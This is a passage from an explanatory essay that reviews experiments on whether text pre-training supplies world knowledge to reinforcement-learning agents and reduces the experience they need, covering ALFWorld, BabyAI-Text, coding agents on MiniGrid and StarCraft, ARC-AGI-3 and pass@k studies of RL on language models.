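### Learning the environment before learning the task

If pre-training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge of consequences, developers can try to fill them before they start RL with a task reward. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the environment's responses in 1,000 episodes and then to imitate an agent's actions, before applying RL. They trained a second agent without the prediction stage. The first agent finished with a higher success rate in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

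Li and colleagues attribute part of this gain to fewer failures caused by "incorrect commonsense priors". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reasoning that could lead to such a failure. An agent in ALFWorld is holding an apple that it has to heat and standing in front of an open microwave. It reasons that the microwave won't work because the apple isn't inside. That is true of real microwaves, which the model learned about from text, but in ALFWorld the command to heat the apple works while the agent is still holding it.

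The experiment does not prove that wrong expectations of this kind held the other agent back. The warmed-up agent also had an extra stage of training, and any extra training on ALFWorld's text might have helped.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested the idea in eight environments and with three small models. They began with expert demonstrations, each a situation s with the expert's action. In every situation they also tried other actions a and recorded what followed. They then trained the model on the loss

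L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the description of the next state. This is the loss of pre-training applied to the results of actions. Afterwards, the same network learned to imitate the expert. The total number of training updates was the same as for a baseline that only imitated the expert.

The method improved the success rate in every environment, by 1 to 18 percentage points. On WebShop, it did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation alone did with all of them. The researchers then continued with RL in three environments. The table shows the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B in two of them.

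| Training before RL | ALFWorld, before RL | ALFWorld, after RL | WebShop, before RL | WebShop, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 77.6% | 0.8% | 64.8% |
| Imitation | 78.1% | 91.4% | 51.6% | 84.4% |
| Predicting results, then imitation | 82.8% | 96.9% | 56.2% | 91.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B, another model in the study, never succeeded on WebShop before training, and RL alone raised its success rate only to 0.8 per cent. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an agent that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. Imitation followed by RL raised the rate to 80.5 per cent, and adding next-state prediction raised it to 91.4 per cent, so learning to predict results helped less than imitating an expert.

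The gains also required more interaction with the environment. In ALFWorld, trying eight alternative actions in each of 21,031 situations took about 168,000 extra steps. These steps needed no reward, which is an advantage where rewards are hard to define, but a fair comparison of sample efficiency would have to count them as experience.

### Rewarding the right meaning

Training on the exact words of the next state can waste effort on phrasing. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses RL to train the predictions themselves. The model reasons about an action, then predicts the next state ŝ′. A separate network E turns the prediction and the real next state s′ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings. The distance between them is

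d = 1 − cos(E(ŝ′), E(s′))

and the model earns a reward of 1 if d is below a set threshold and 0 otherwise. The training data comes from the model's own attempts at the tasks, with no expert and no reward for success.

In ALFWorld, training on predictions raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent. Ordinary RL with a reward for success raised it to 81.0 per cent, and combining the two raised it to 87.9 per cent. In τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent, training on predictions raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 31.9 to 38.8 per cent. Ordinary RL reached 38.0 per cent, and the combination reached 43.7 per cent.

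Training the model to reproduce the exact wording worked much worse, lowering its success rate in ALFWorld to 2.8 per cent. RL then raised it to 80.4 per cent, no better than RL without the extra stage. The researchers also repeated Zhang's method on ALFWorld. Imitation alone gave 82.5 per cent, and adding next-state prediction gave 83.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their imitation baseline was stronger than Zhang's, which left less room to improve, but the result makes the earlier gain on this benchmark seem less certain.

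### Whether better predictions caused the gains

Che and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next state in ALFWorld, and rewarded each copy differently. They rewarded one for matching the real result of the action, another for matching the result of an unrelated action from the same data, and a third by coin flip. A separate language model judged whether each copy's predictions described the results correctly.

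| Reward during training | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Match with the real result | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Match with an unrelated result | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

The copy trained on unrelated results became much worse at prediction but kept about 89 per cent of the gain in single-attempt success. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from knowledge of consequences. All three trained copies considered more alternatives before acting and spent far less time repeating the same cycle of actions. When the prompt no longer listed the allowed actions, the copy trained on real results had the lowest success rate, at 9.0 per cent, against more than 14 per cent for the others.

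This conflicts with a control in the reinforcement world model study. When the researchers rewarded a model only for using the correct format, its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 13.0 to 15.1 per cent, so they concluded that the larger gain came from learning about the environment. The results may differ because the format is easy to master. Once every attempt in a group earns the same reward, this kind of RL produces no update, so training almost stops. Rewards assigned by coin flip keep varying, so the model keeps changing. If this explanation is right, the format control was too weak to rule out what Che and colleagues found.

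Training on correct results did help somewhat, since that copy had the highest success rate in a single attempt, about 7 points above the copy trained on coin flips. These figures were also measured before any RL with a reward for success, so they don't show whether better predictions would help more during that RL.

The same experiment suggests how much the model had already learned. In ALFWorld, training on coin flips raised the share of correct predictions by 7 points, and training on real results raised it by 11. Coin flips contain no information about ALFWorld, so the model must have been failing to use some of what it had learned. The model had much more to learn in ScienceWorld, where training on real results almost doubled the share, from 37 to 72 per cent, while coin flips slightly lowered it.

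### What the predictions imply for the dispute

The strong version of Sutton's objection is hard to reconcile with a language model predicting most of ALFWorld's responses without special training on the game. Some of the model's knowledge may have come from published transcripts, since the game is several years old. But it could easily have learned from ordinary text that opening a cabinet reveals what is inside.

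These environments are also unusually favourable to such knowledge because their programmers described household and laboratory work in the terms people normally use. In ALFWorld, heating an apple is one command with one result, and an agent cannot overheat the apple or burn itself. Accurate predictions there show that a model knows the consequences of actions in as much detail as people give when describing them.

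The almost perfect predictions came only after training on records of what actions had done, which supports Sutton's view that knowledge of consequences has to come from experience. The result does not support his view that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of learning. Li and colleagues used next-token prediction too, and added the data that pre-training had lacked, which came from the experience of a different model, GPT-4o.

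Some of the missing data could never have been in a general corpus. A person new to WebShop would not know its shop's catalogue either, and a person new to ALFWorld would have to discover by trial that its microwave can heat an apple still in the agent's hand. Researchers could measure how incomplete a model's knowledge is by human standards by giving people the same prompts and scoring their predictions the same way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a related test, in which a model sees the situation before and after an action and must pick the action from several options. The strongest models scored well below people.

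The harder problem for people who expect pre-training to make RL efficient is that an agent may not act on its predictions. In the microwave example, the agent wrongly predicted that heating the apple would fail, but completed the task because it had a habit of trying things anyway.

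## Whether text pre-training reduces the experience an agent needs

The most direct way to measure how much pre-training reduces the experience an agent needs is to train two copies on the same task, one with pre-training and one without, and count their steps. Researchers have seldom done this with large networks, partly because the copy without pre-training may never learn the task. In existing comparisons, pre-trained agents need far fewer steps in environments that people can describe in words, but it is much less clear whether the reduction comes from knowledge of the world.

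### What a clean comparison needs

In a clean test, two agents share an architecture, an environment and an RL algorithm, but one starts from random weights and the other from weights pre-trained on text. Each agent is trained until it reaches a chosen success rate. The number of environment steps the first agent needs, divided by the number the second needs, is the factor by which pre-training has cut the experience required.

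That factor alone would not show that the network had learned anything about the world. Random weights are a poor starting point for a large network, and almost any training might improve them. A third copy, pre-trained on sequences that mean nothing, separates the two effects:

N(random) / N(text) = [N(random) / N(nonsense)] × [N(nonsense) / N(text)]

Suppose the random copy needs a million steps, the nonsense copy 250,000 and the text copy 200,000. Pre-training on text then reduces the experience needed by a factor of five, but pre-training on nonsense reduces it by a factor of four, so the content of the text accounts for a factor of only 1.25.

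The environment also has to be new to the network. If the corpus contains a game's rules or somebody's solution, the agent may need little experience because the network was trained on text about that game. This is a benefit of pre-training, but it doesn't show what happens in an environment nobody has described, where Sutton's objection is strongest. None of the following experiments meets all these conditions.

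### A language model and its untrained copy

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model with a nearly identical network that lacked most of its pre-training. The environment, BabyAI-Text, is a version of the BabyAI grid world that describes in words what the agent sees, for example that a yellow box is two steps to the left and one step forward. The agent chooses among six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". Its tasks range from walking to an object to unlocking a door, and each room contains eight objects irrelevant to the task.

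The language model was Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters, whose training text included many written instructions. Its input was the task and the agent's latest observations. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of each command's tokens to get the probability that the model would continue the text with that command. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and drew the action from them. Before RL adjusted the weights, the agent's policy was therefore the model's prediction of which command would come next in the text.

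| Agent | Pre-trained on text | What it observes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | Yes | Text | 80% after 250,000 steps, 90% after about 600,000 |
| Untrained copy of Flan-T5 | Only its representations of single words | Text | Under 20% after 1.5 million |
| Small text agent | No | Text | Under 20% after 1.5 million |
| Small symbolic agent | No | Numbers that encode the grid | Almost 40% after 1.5 million |

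The pre-trained model passed 80 per cent, while its untrained copy was still below 20 per cent after six times as many steps. The averages are somewhat too high for every agent, because easy tasks finish sooner and so make up a larger share of the completed episodes.

Part of the gap arises because an agent that starts from scratch in BabyAI-Text has to learn what the sentences mean as well as how to act. Carta and colleagues gave the two small agents a trivial task, in which they always had to walk to a red ball in an otherwise empty room. The agent that saw numbers learned faster than the one that read descriptions, even though its RL algorithm normally needs more experience.

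The untrained copy also differed from the original in its output layer, which had one unit for each command instead of covering about 32,000 tokens. When the researchers kept the original layer's design and randomized all the network's weights except its word representations, the network failed to learn even to walk to an object in the time they allowed. A large network with random weights may simply be hard to train on rare rewards. The symbolic agent, with about a million parameters and no pre-training, did better than the untrained network, which had 780 million.

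Pre-trained models do not always do better in such comparisons. Carta and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in ScienceWorld by Ruoyao Wang and colleagues, in which language models trained to imitate expert play did worse than a much smaller network trained with RL from random weights. Because the training methods also differed, the language models may have done worse because of imitation learning rather than pre-training.

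### What the pre-trained weights supplied

Pre-training could have supplied a policy prior, a transition model or useful features, and some of Carta and colleagues' further experiments help distinguish these possibilities. They ran most of the experiments only twice, so small differences in the results mean little.

In the simple walking task, only the commands for turning left, turning right and moving forward are useful. With just those three, the pre-trained model was hardly ahead of its nearest rival after 50,000 steps. With six useless commands added, including "sleep" and "think", it led by 35 percentage points. Much of its early advantage therefore came from ignoring commands that nobody would give to a person walking across a room. A policy prior is enough for this, because the model can ignore "sleep" without predicting its effect.

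Another agent kept all the pre-trained weights except the output layer, which the researchers replaced with a new one. It took about 250,000 steps to overtake the untrained networks. Its internal features were intact, so it should have learned quickly if they were the main benefit of pre-training. The delay suggests that the early advantage depended on the model's existing tendency to write certain commands in certain situations. Carta and colleagues instead suggest that the agent was slow because the last pre-trained layer arranges its information for 32,000 possible tokens, which makes it hard for six new output units to use.

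The researchers also swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right". The agent started off worse but then improved at about the usual speed, whereas an agent that relied on knowing what these commands do should have learned more slowly. Being wrong about two commands does little to slow learning when the agent uses them constantly and sees the result each time.

The model found no reliable way to unlock a door in 1.5 million steps. Knowledge of the world should have helped most with this task, since any large corpus contains the fact that locked doors need keys. Carta and colleagues tracked the model's probabilities in fixed test situations and concluded that it had not connected the door with the key. The model may have been too small to use the fact. In the walking task, an 80-million-parameter version learned far less well than the 780-million one, and pre-training seemed to matter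 only above a certain size. These results therefore probably underestimate how much pre-training helps a much larger model.

### Goals suggested by a language model

A language model can also reduce the experience an agent needs without choosing any of its actions. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used one to guide an RL agent's exploration. Their main environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. At each step, OpenAI's Codex was given a description of the scene and suggested goals, such as chopping down a tree. A smaller language model produced embeddings of the goal and of a description of what the agent had just done, and the agent earned a reward if the two were similar enough.

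About 65 per cent of the suggestions were sensible and possible in the game. Another 14 per cent did not suit the current situation, 16 per cent defied common sense, and 5 per cent were things that Crafter doesn't allow, such as building a house. In this last group, knowledge from text was right about the real world but wrong for the game. According to Du and colleagues, agents trained in this way tried a wider range of sensible behaviours than other agents that explored without a reward from the game, and later usually matched or beat them on specific tasks.

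The researchers had also changed the game in a way that favoured common sense. Crafter normally has a single "do" action, which attacks zombies and eats plants. They replaced it with specific verb-noun pairs, including useless ones such as "eat zombie", so an agent without guidance had many more pointless things to try. As in BabyAI-Text, much of the benefit came from knowing which actions to leave out. The agent still had to learn from its own experience how to carry out each suggestion.

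People seem to benefit from similar knowledge. In a 2018 study cited by Du and colleagues, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people explore a video game much less effectively when its objects no longer look like keys, ladders or snakes. Researchers could test language models similarly by keeping a game's rules and replacing all its names. Carta and colleagues replaced some names after training, using invented objects such as a "faze dax", and the success rate fell by 13 per cent. To measure how much the names help an agent learn, they would have had to replace them before training.

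### Pre-training on sequences without meaning

The strongest reason to doubt that text pre-training helps by supplying world knowledge is that it can also help on tasks that contain no words. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) took networks pre-trained on language and trained them further on recorded episodes of games and simulated robots. These networks got better results than networks that started from random weights.

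Facts in Wikipedia seem unlikely to help a network move a simulated leg when its inputs are unlabelled joint angles. In 2023 Zecheng Wang and colleagues ran the control that was missing, pre-training the same kind of network on synthetic sequences generated by a simple random process. The gains were similar to those from pre-training on text. In the notation above, the nonsense copy gave most of the benefit, so the content of the text could explain little of it. Pre-training may just have left the weights in a state from which further training works well.

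Both experiments used offline RL, so they measured how well a network learns from a fixed dataset, not how many steps it has to take in an environment.

The same explanation can't account for all of Flan-T5's advantage in BabyAI-Text. Pre-training on random sequences would not teach a network to prefer "go forward" to "sleep", or to understand a description of a room. But it might make the network's 780 million weights easier to train on rare rewards than if they started out random. Only a test of a third copy of Flan-T5, pre-trained on random sequences, could show how much of the sixfold saving would remain.

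### Programs in place of trained networks

Pre-trained models have since become good enough to do some of these tasks without RL. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent to write game-playing programs. The agent ran each program, studied the scores and recorded episodes, and revised the program, within a limit of 1,600 episodes per game. It could not train a neural network.

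In one condition, the agent could also read the environment's source code, which is a transition model because it contains the exact rules for how actions change the state. In the other, the agent had only a description of the task and the format of the observations and actions. The finished programs received the same observations as the RL agents and ran without further help from GPT-6 Astra.

Each row of the table gives the average over four tasks. The RL methods learned from scratch, training for about two million steps on StarCraft and ten million on the others.

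| Environment | Standard RL | Programs written without source code | Programs written with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, win rate | 42.7% (QMIX) | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| MiniGrid, success rate | 28.5% (DQN) | 100% | 100% |
| Coordination games, score (higher is better) | −69.7 (MAPPO) | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Landing and walking, score | 122 (PPO) | 195 | 212 |

The StarCraft average combines very different battles. In two of them, QMIX won 6 and 0 per cent of the time, while the programs written without source code won 93 and 94 per cent. In a battle of eight marines against nine, QMIX won 95 per cent of the time and the programs won 79 per cent. The programs therefore had their largest advantage in battles where RL from scratch hardly ever won, as expected from the calculations about success rates.

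### How many steps the programs needed

For the condition with source code, Zhang and colleagues counted the steps up to the point where a program first reached a target in a 100-episode test. In MiniGrid, the target was 80 per cent success. The table compares some of these counts with those for the most efficient RL method on each task.

| Task | RL from scratch | Agent with source code | Ratio |
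|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 400,000 (DreamerV3) | 1,789 | 224 |
| FourRooms | 3,100,000 (DreamerV3) | 3,651 | 849 |
| Landing a spacecraft without wind | 1,100,000 (DreamerV3) | 20,316 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 633,333 (PPO) | 529,773 | 1.2 |

DreamerV3 is a model-based method that learns its own transition model from experience. DQN, the other standard method on DoorKey, never reached the target in ten million steps.

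The smallest step counts consist mostly of steps spent on testing. Episodes in one of the coordination games last up to 25 steps, so a test of 100 episodes takes up to 2,500. The agent's average for that game is exactly 2,500, so it reached the target in its first full test in all three runs, with no earlier trials. In DoorKey, 1,789 steps is about 18 per episode over 100 episodes, roughly what a competent player needs to fetch the key and reach the goal. The agent had evidently written a nearly correct program before it took many steps. By contrast, DreamerV3 used its 400,000 steps to learn the task, and that figure excludes its test episodes.

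That comparison shows what an agent can do with an exact transition model. The condition without source code is more relevant to pre-training, but Zhang and colleagues report no step counts for it. In DoorKey, the agent could have taken over a million steps (1,600 episodes of up to 640 steps each), so its success rate alone doesn't show that it needed less experience than DreamerV3.

Judging by the cost figures, it probably made far fewer attempts than that. In MiniGrid, the agent without source code produced an average of 3,300 tokens per task, including its reasoning, compared with 5,300 for the agent that could read the code. That is enough for a short program and perhaps a few corrections. At OpenAI's prices, each task cost about 47 cents without the code and 91 cents with it. In the other environments, the agent without the code used between 41,000 and 70,000 tokens per task, so it probably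 revised those programs much more.

A coding agent also learns more from each step than a standard RL algorithm does. It can read the record of a failed episode, notice that the player walked into a wall, and change the rule responsible. DQN or PPO has to infer from many rewards which of its actions were mistakes. The coding agent therefore needs fewer steps partly because it can reason about its experience, which would help whatever it had known beforehand.

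### What the source code added

All the programs for the four MiniGrid tasks reached 100 per cent with or without the source code, and the differences in the coordination games were tiny. In these tasks, the agent's general knowledge and a few trials were as useful as an exact transition model.

The code made a small difference in FourRooms, where the agent has to find a goal in a grid divided into four rooms. Each inner wall has exactly one opening. The agents that had read this in the code wrote programs that treated the rest of a wall as solid after seeing one opening, and these programs took an average of 28.4 steps per episode. The other programs treated unseen squares as unknown and explored them, taking an average of 34.4 steps.

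The difference was much larger in Kitchen, where a simulated robot arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, switch on a light and slide open a cabinet. The agent worked from recordings of earlier attempts and could not test its programs. On the set of recordings with fewer complete successes, programs written with the source code finished all four jobs in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 3 per cent for programs written without it.

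Pre-training on text had certainly given GPT-6 Astra the idea of opening a microwave, but not this simulator's test for it, which counts the microwave as open when a number describing its door comes within 0.3 of −0.75. The recordings showed when the robot had earned a reward, but not which object had earned it. The code supplied the measurements, so one of the agents could calculate which object had reached its target and sort the recorded movements accordingly.

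### Benchmarks that the model may have read about

These environments are public, and most are several years old. Their source code, documentation and many solutions are on the internet, so withholding the code from the agent's computer did not remove whatever GPT-6 Astra had learned about it in pre-training. The task documents also listed the scenarios, which would have made them easy to recognise. An agent that remembers how MiniGrid works doesn't need to discover it, so its success would be weak evidence of how it would do in a new environment.

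The two examples above suggest that GPT-6 Astra's memory of the environments' code was at least incomplete. If it had recalled the code for FourRooms, its programs could have used the rule about openings. The code for Kitchen is also public, and recalling it would have helped a great deal. But the agent may have remembered the better-known environments more fully, and it had little reason to recall the FourRooms rule because it was already succeeding there every time.

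OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with RL after pre-training, and that training presumably included a great deal of programming. Its skill at writing and correcting programs is therefore partly a product of trial and error in other environments. It may have needed less experience in DoorKey because of this earlier RL as well as the text it was trained on.

The experiment also does not compare two starting points for the same learner. An untrained copy of GPT-6 Astra could not write a program, so Zhang and colleagues compared the trained model with other methods that use different networks. Writing a program also leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the researchers gave the MiniGrid programs a smaller view of the grid, which changed the format of the observations, the programs' success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra then revised the programs from the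 source code, without playing any episodes, and they succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. The general understanding of the games needed for this repair was in GPT-6 Astra, not in the programs it had written.

### Tasks that depend on balance and grip

The agent's advantage shrank on tasks that required fine control of a body. Even with the source code, it needed 529,773 steps to learn to walk on two legs, only about a sixth fewer than PPO. DreamerV3 also ended up walking better than the agent's programs did.

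It did even worse at controlling simulated bodies from recordings alone. The scores below are averages, with 100 being expert performance. The agent had the source code for these tests but could not try out its programs.

| Recorded tasks | Agent with source code | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Running and hopping (MuJoCo) | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand (Adroit) | 17.4 | 34.8 |

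Simply imitating the recorded actions worked best for the robot hand. Even knowing the rules exactly was not enough to write down a good way of holding a pen.

One of the walking programs shows how the agent could go wrong. It had chosen between candidate programs mainly by how well they predicted the actions in successful recordings. The chosen program predicted those actions more accurately than a simpler one, but scored only 3.7. In this environment, each step earns 1 point for staying upright, plus the walker's forward speed, minus a charge for effort of at most 0.006. If R is the total reward, T the number of steps and Δt the length of a step, the distance walked is at most

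Δt (R − T + 0.006T)

This was negative in 67 of the 100 test episodes, so the walker definitely went backwards in those. Copying good actions did not keep the walker in the situations where those actions work.

The pattern fits Xu and colleagues' finding that language models' ratings of words match people's least well where bodily movement is involved. But it doesn't prove that missing text was the cause. A program made of explicit rules may be a poor way to control a leg, however much its author knows, and a neural network that started from the same knowledge might have done better. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such programs as a starting point for RL, which would test more directly how much experience the model's knowledge saves the agent.

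### Games invented for the test

The ARC Prize Foundation avoided the problem of familiar benchmarks by inventing new games for ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out from its own moves what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people. If people clear a level in about 40 actions, a system that takes 400 earns only a small part of the credit. The measure is therefore close to sample efficiency, except that the system learns within its context and its weights stay fixed.

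People can solve all the games. When the games were released, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

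GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs for MiniGrid and StarCraft. It also needs few actions in ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it could not have read, so memory of published code is less likely to explain all of its success with those programs. But the ARC-AGI-3 format had been public for six months by then, so developers could have trained their models on similar games.

The leading models of March had been pre-trained on an enormous amount of text and still scored under 1 per cent, so pre-training on text was not enough to make them efficient in unfamiliar games. The later improvement may have come from better pre-training, more RL or both, and we can't tell which from the published scores. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points with the same weights, so much of its efficiency depended on how it kept track of what it had already seen in the game.

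## Whether reinforcement learning corrects what the model inherited from text

An agent that starts from text inherits the text's mistakes as well as its knowledge. A few trials can outweigh even a strongly held false belief, but a strong belief also makes the agent less likely to run those trials. Experiments on language models suggest that reinforcement learning works well when the model already produces the right behaviour occasionally, and usually fails when it never does.

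### How much evidence a wrong belief needs

Suppose an agent has read that the green blocks in a game are deadly, when in fact they are harmless. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by a factor for each observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | text is right) / P(observation | text is wrong)

Suppose the agent has learned from text to put the odds that the blocks are deadly at 19 to 1. If a deadly block kills the player in eight touches out of nine, the player is nine times as likely to survive touching a harmless one. Each touch the player survives therefore divides the odds by 9. After the first, the odds are still about 2.1 to 1 that the blocks are deadly, but after the second they are about 4.3 to 1 that the blocks are harmless.

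If the odds in favour of the text start at 9,999 to 1, four touches reduce them to 1.5 to 1, and a fifth shifts them to 5.9 to 1 against it. The starting odds are more than 500 times those of the first belief, but overturning them takes only three more touches, because the number of touches needed grows with the logarithm of the odds.

### Waiting for the first trial

An agent that predicts green blocks are deadly will avoid them. If it touches one with probability p on each attempt, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get its first evidence of whether they are.

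Suppose the probability that the agent touches a green block equals the probability it assigns to green blocks being harmless. If it starts with odds of 19 to 1 against their being harmless, it takes 20 attempts on average to touch one. The first touch makes it more likely to touch another, so it needs only about 23 attempts in all for the two touches that change its mind. At 9,999 to 1, it needs five touches, which take about 11,250 attempts. The first touch alone takes 10,000, so nearly 90 per cent of the delay comes before the agent has any evidence.

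RL on a language model has the same difficulty, although it doesn't follow Bayes' rule. It can reinforce the right behaviour only after the model has tried it, and if every attempt fails, there is no update. The ALFWorld agent that wrongly predicted the microwave wouldn't work got evidence to the contrary only because it tried the command anyway.

### Advice and experience in unfamiliar games

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and a computer model combine advice with experience. It used ten video games whose objects were plain coloured squares, so players had to discover what each colour did. Of 120 participants, 40 learned only by playing, 40 also read advice from an earlier human player, and 40 also read advice written by the model.

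The computer model considers many possible theories T of a game, each a short program that states the rules. It compares them using

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) P(L | T) P(T)

where E is the player's experience and L is the advice. To estimate P(E | T), it runs the theory as a game and counts how often the observed events occur. P(L | T) comes from the language model Llama 3.1, and is the probability that it would write the advice L if it had been told that the rules were T. The system therefore uses a language model just as Sutton describes one, to predict what a person would say. Bayes' rule turns that prediction into evidence about what will happen.

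Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the computer model. Llama 3.1 playing alone usually solved no levels in seven of the ten games, and advice did not significantly help it. A standard deep RL agent solved no levels in its first ten lives. Much of the computer model's success therefore came from how it represented and tested rules, which it wrote in a language the researchers had given it.

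About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a person and a copy of the computer model both read that harmless green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided them completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. These are only two cases, but they match the delay in the calculation above.

Correct advice can also narrow exploration. Colas and colleagues had ten copies of the computer model play in turn, each with two lives, and leave advice for the next. Performance improved over the generations in most games. But one game had two workable strategies, and a message could describe only one. In that game, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones, which the researchers attribute partly to advice steering them away from the other strategy.

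### Success over many attempts

Researchers who study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards ask whether it gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. If it does only the second, it can correct a wrong answer only when the base model sometimes gives the right one.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

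1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves 60 of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 on average and the trained model solves 54. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model solves 60.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share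 solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard arithmetic problems that it had answered correctly, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. For two competition problems, they also found that the base model already assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

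Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts. For these models, imitation added abilities that RL had not, which fits poorly with Sutton's view. But in each task the model wrote one answer and received one reward, with no response from an environment along the way, so the results are weak evidence about whether RL can correct a transition model. Yue and colleagues suggest that this lack of interaction may explain why RL added so little.

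Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, disputes this conclusion. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. It gained most where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks its success over many attempts stayed the same or fell.

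A starting model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have the ability to solve it. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 97 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts. RL may have found such rare successes and made them common. Whether RL did this or added a new ability matters less for correcting mistakes, because a model that was right only once in 10,000 attempts was of no use on that problem before the training.

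### Experiments that control both stages

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text most language models were pre-trained on, so researchers have built small models whose entire training they control. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

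RL made the networks more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but not more likely to solve it at least once in 128 attempts, when the problems were of lengths they had already seen. Yue and colleagues had found the same. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the networks could solve occasionally, improved success within 128 attempts even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on very long problems helped less because the networks almost never solved them. The two sides of the dispute may therefore have been testing problems of different difficulty.

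A second experiment varied the pre-training data. The same arithmetic problem can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The data included problems of every length in one setting, but only the simplest in another. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data or less, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. When it made up 1 per cent, the networks could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting after RL. Zhang and colleagues' results thus support Patel's view that RL needs something from pre-training, though a very small amount was enough for their networks.

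Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether RL can teach language models to combine operations they have already learned separately. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly. They then had to apply two to four operations in a row, using both kinds, and RL rewarded only solutions in which every step was correct. Some copies of the models were first trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt before and after RL.

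| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without combined examples, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. Two of them learned nothing from RL, but Gemma improved a great deal. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

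The two Qwen models also faced the 1/p wait, though they had no false belief to overcome. They knew both operations but combined them too rarely to earn a reward. A hundred examples helped more than RL could by itself. If the same holds for large models, RL will correct some of the mistakes they inherited from text only after developers have added text that demonstrates the right behaviour.

### Gains from random rewards

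RL can raise a model's test scores without correcting what it learned from text. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. When they instead rewarded the model for matching wrong answers, its accuracy rose by 24.1 points.

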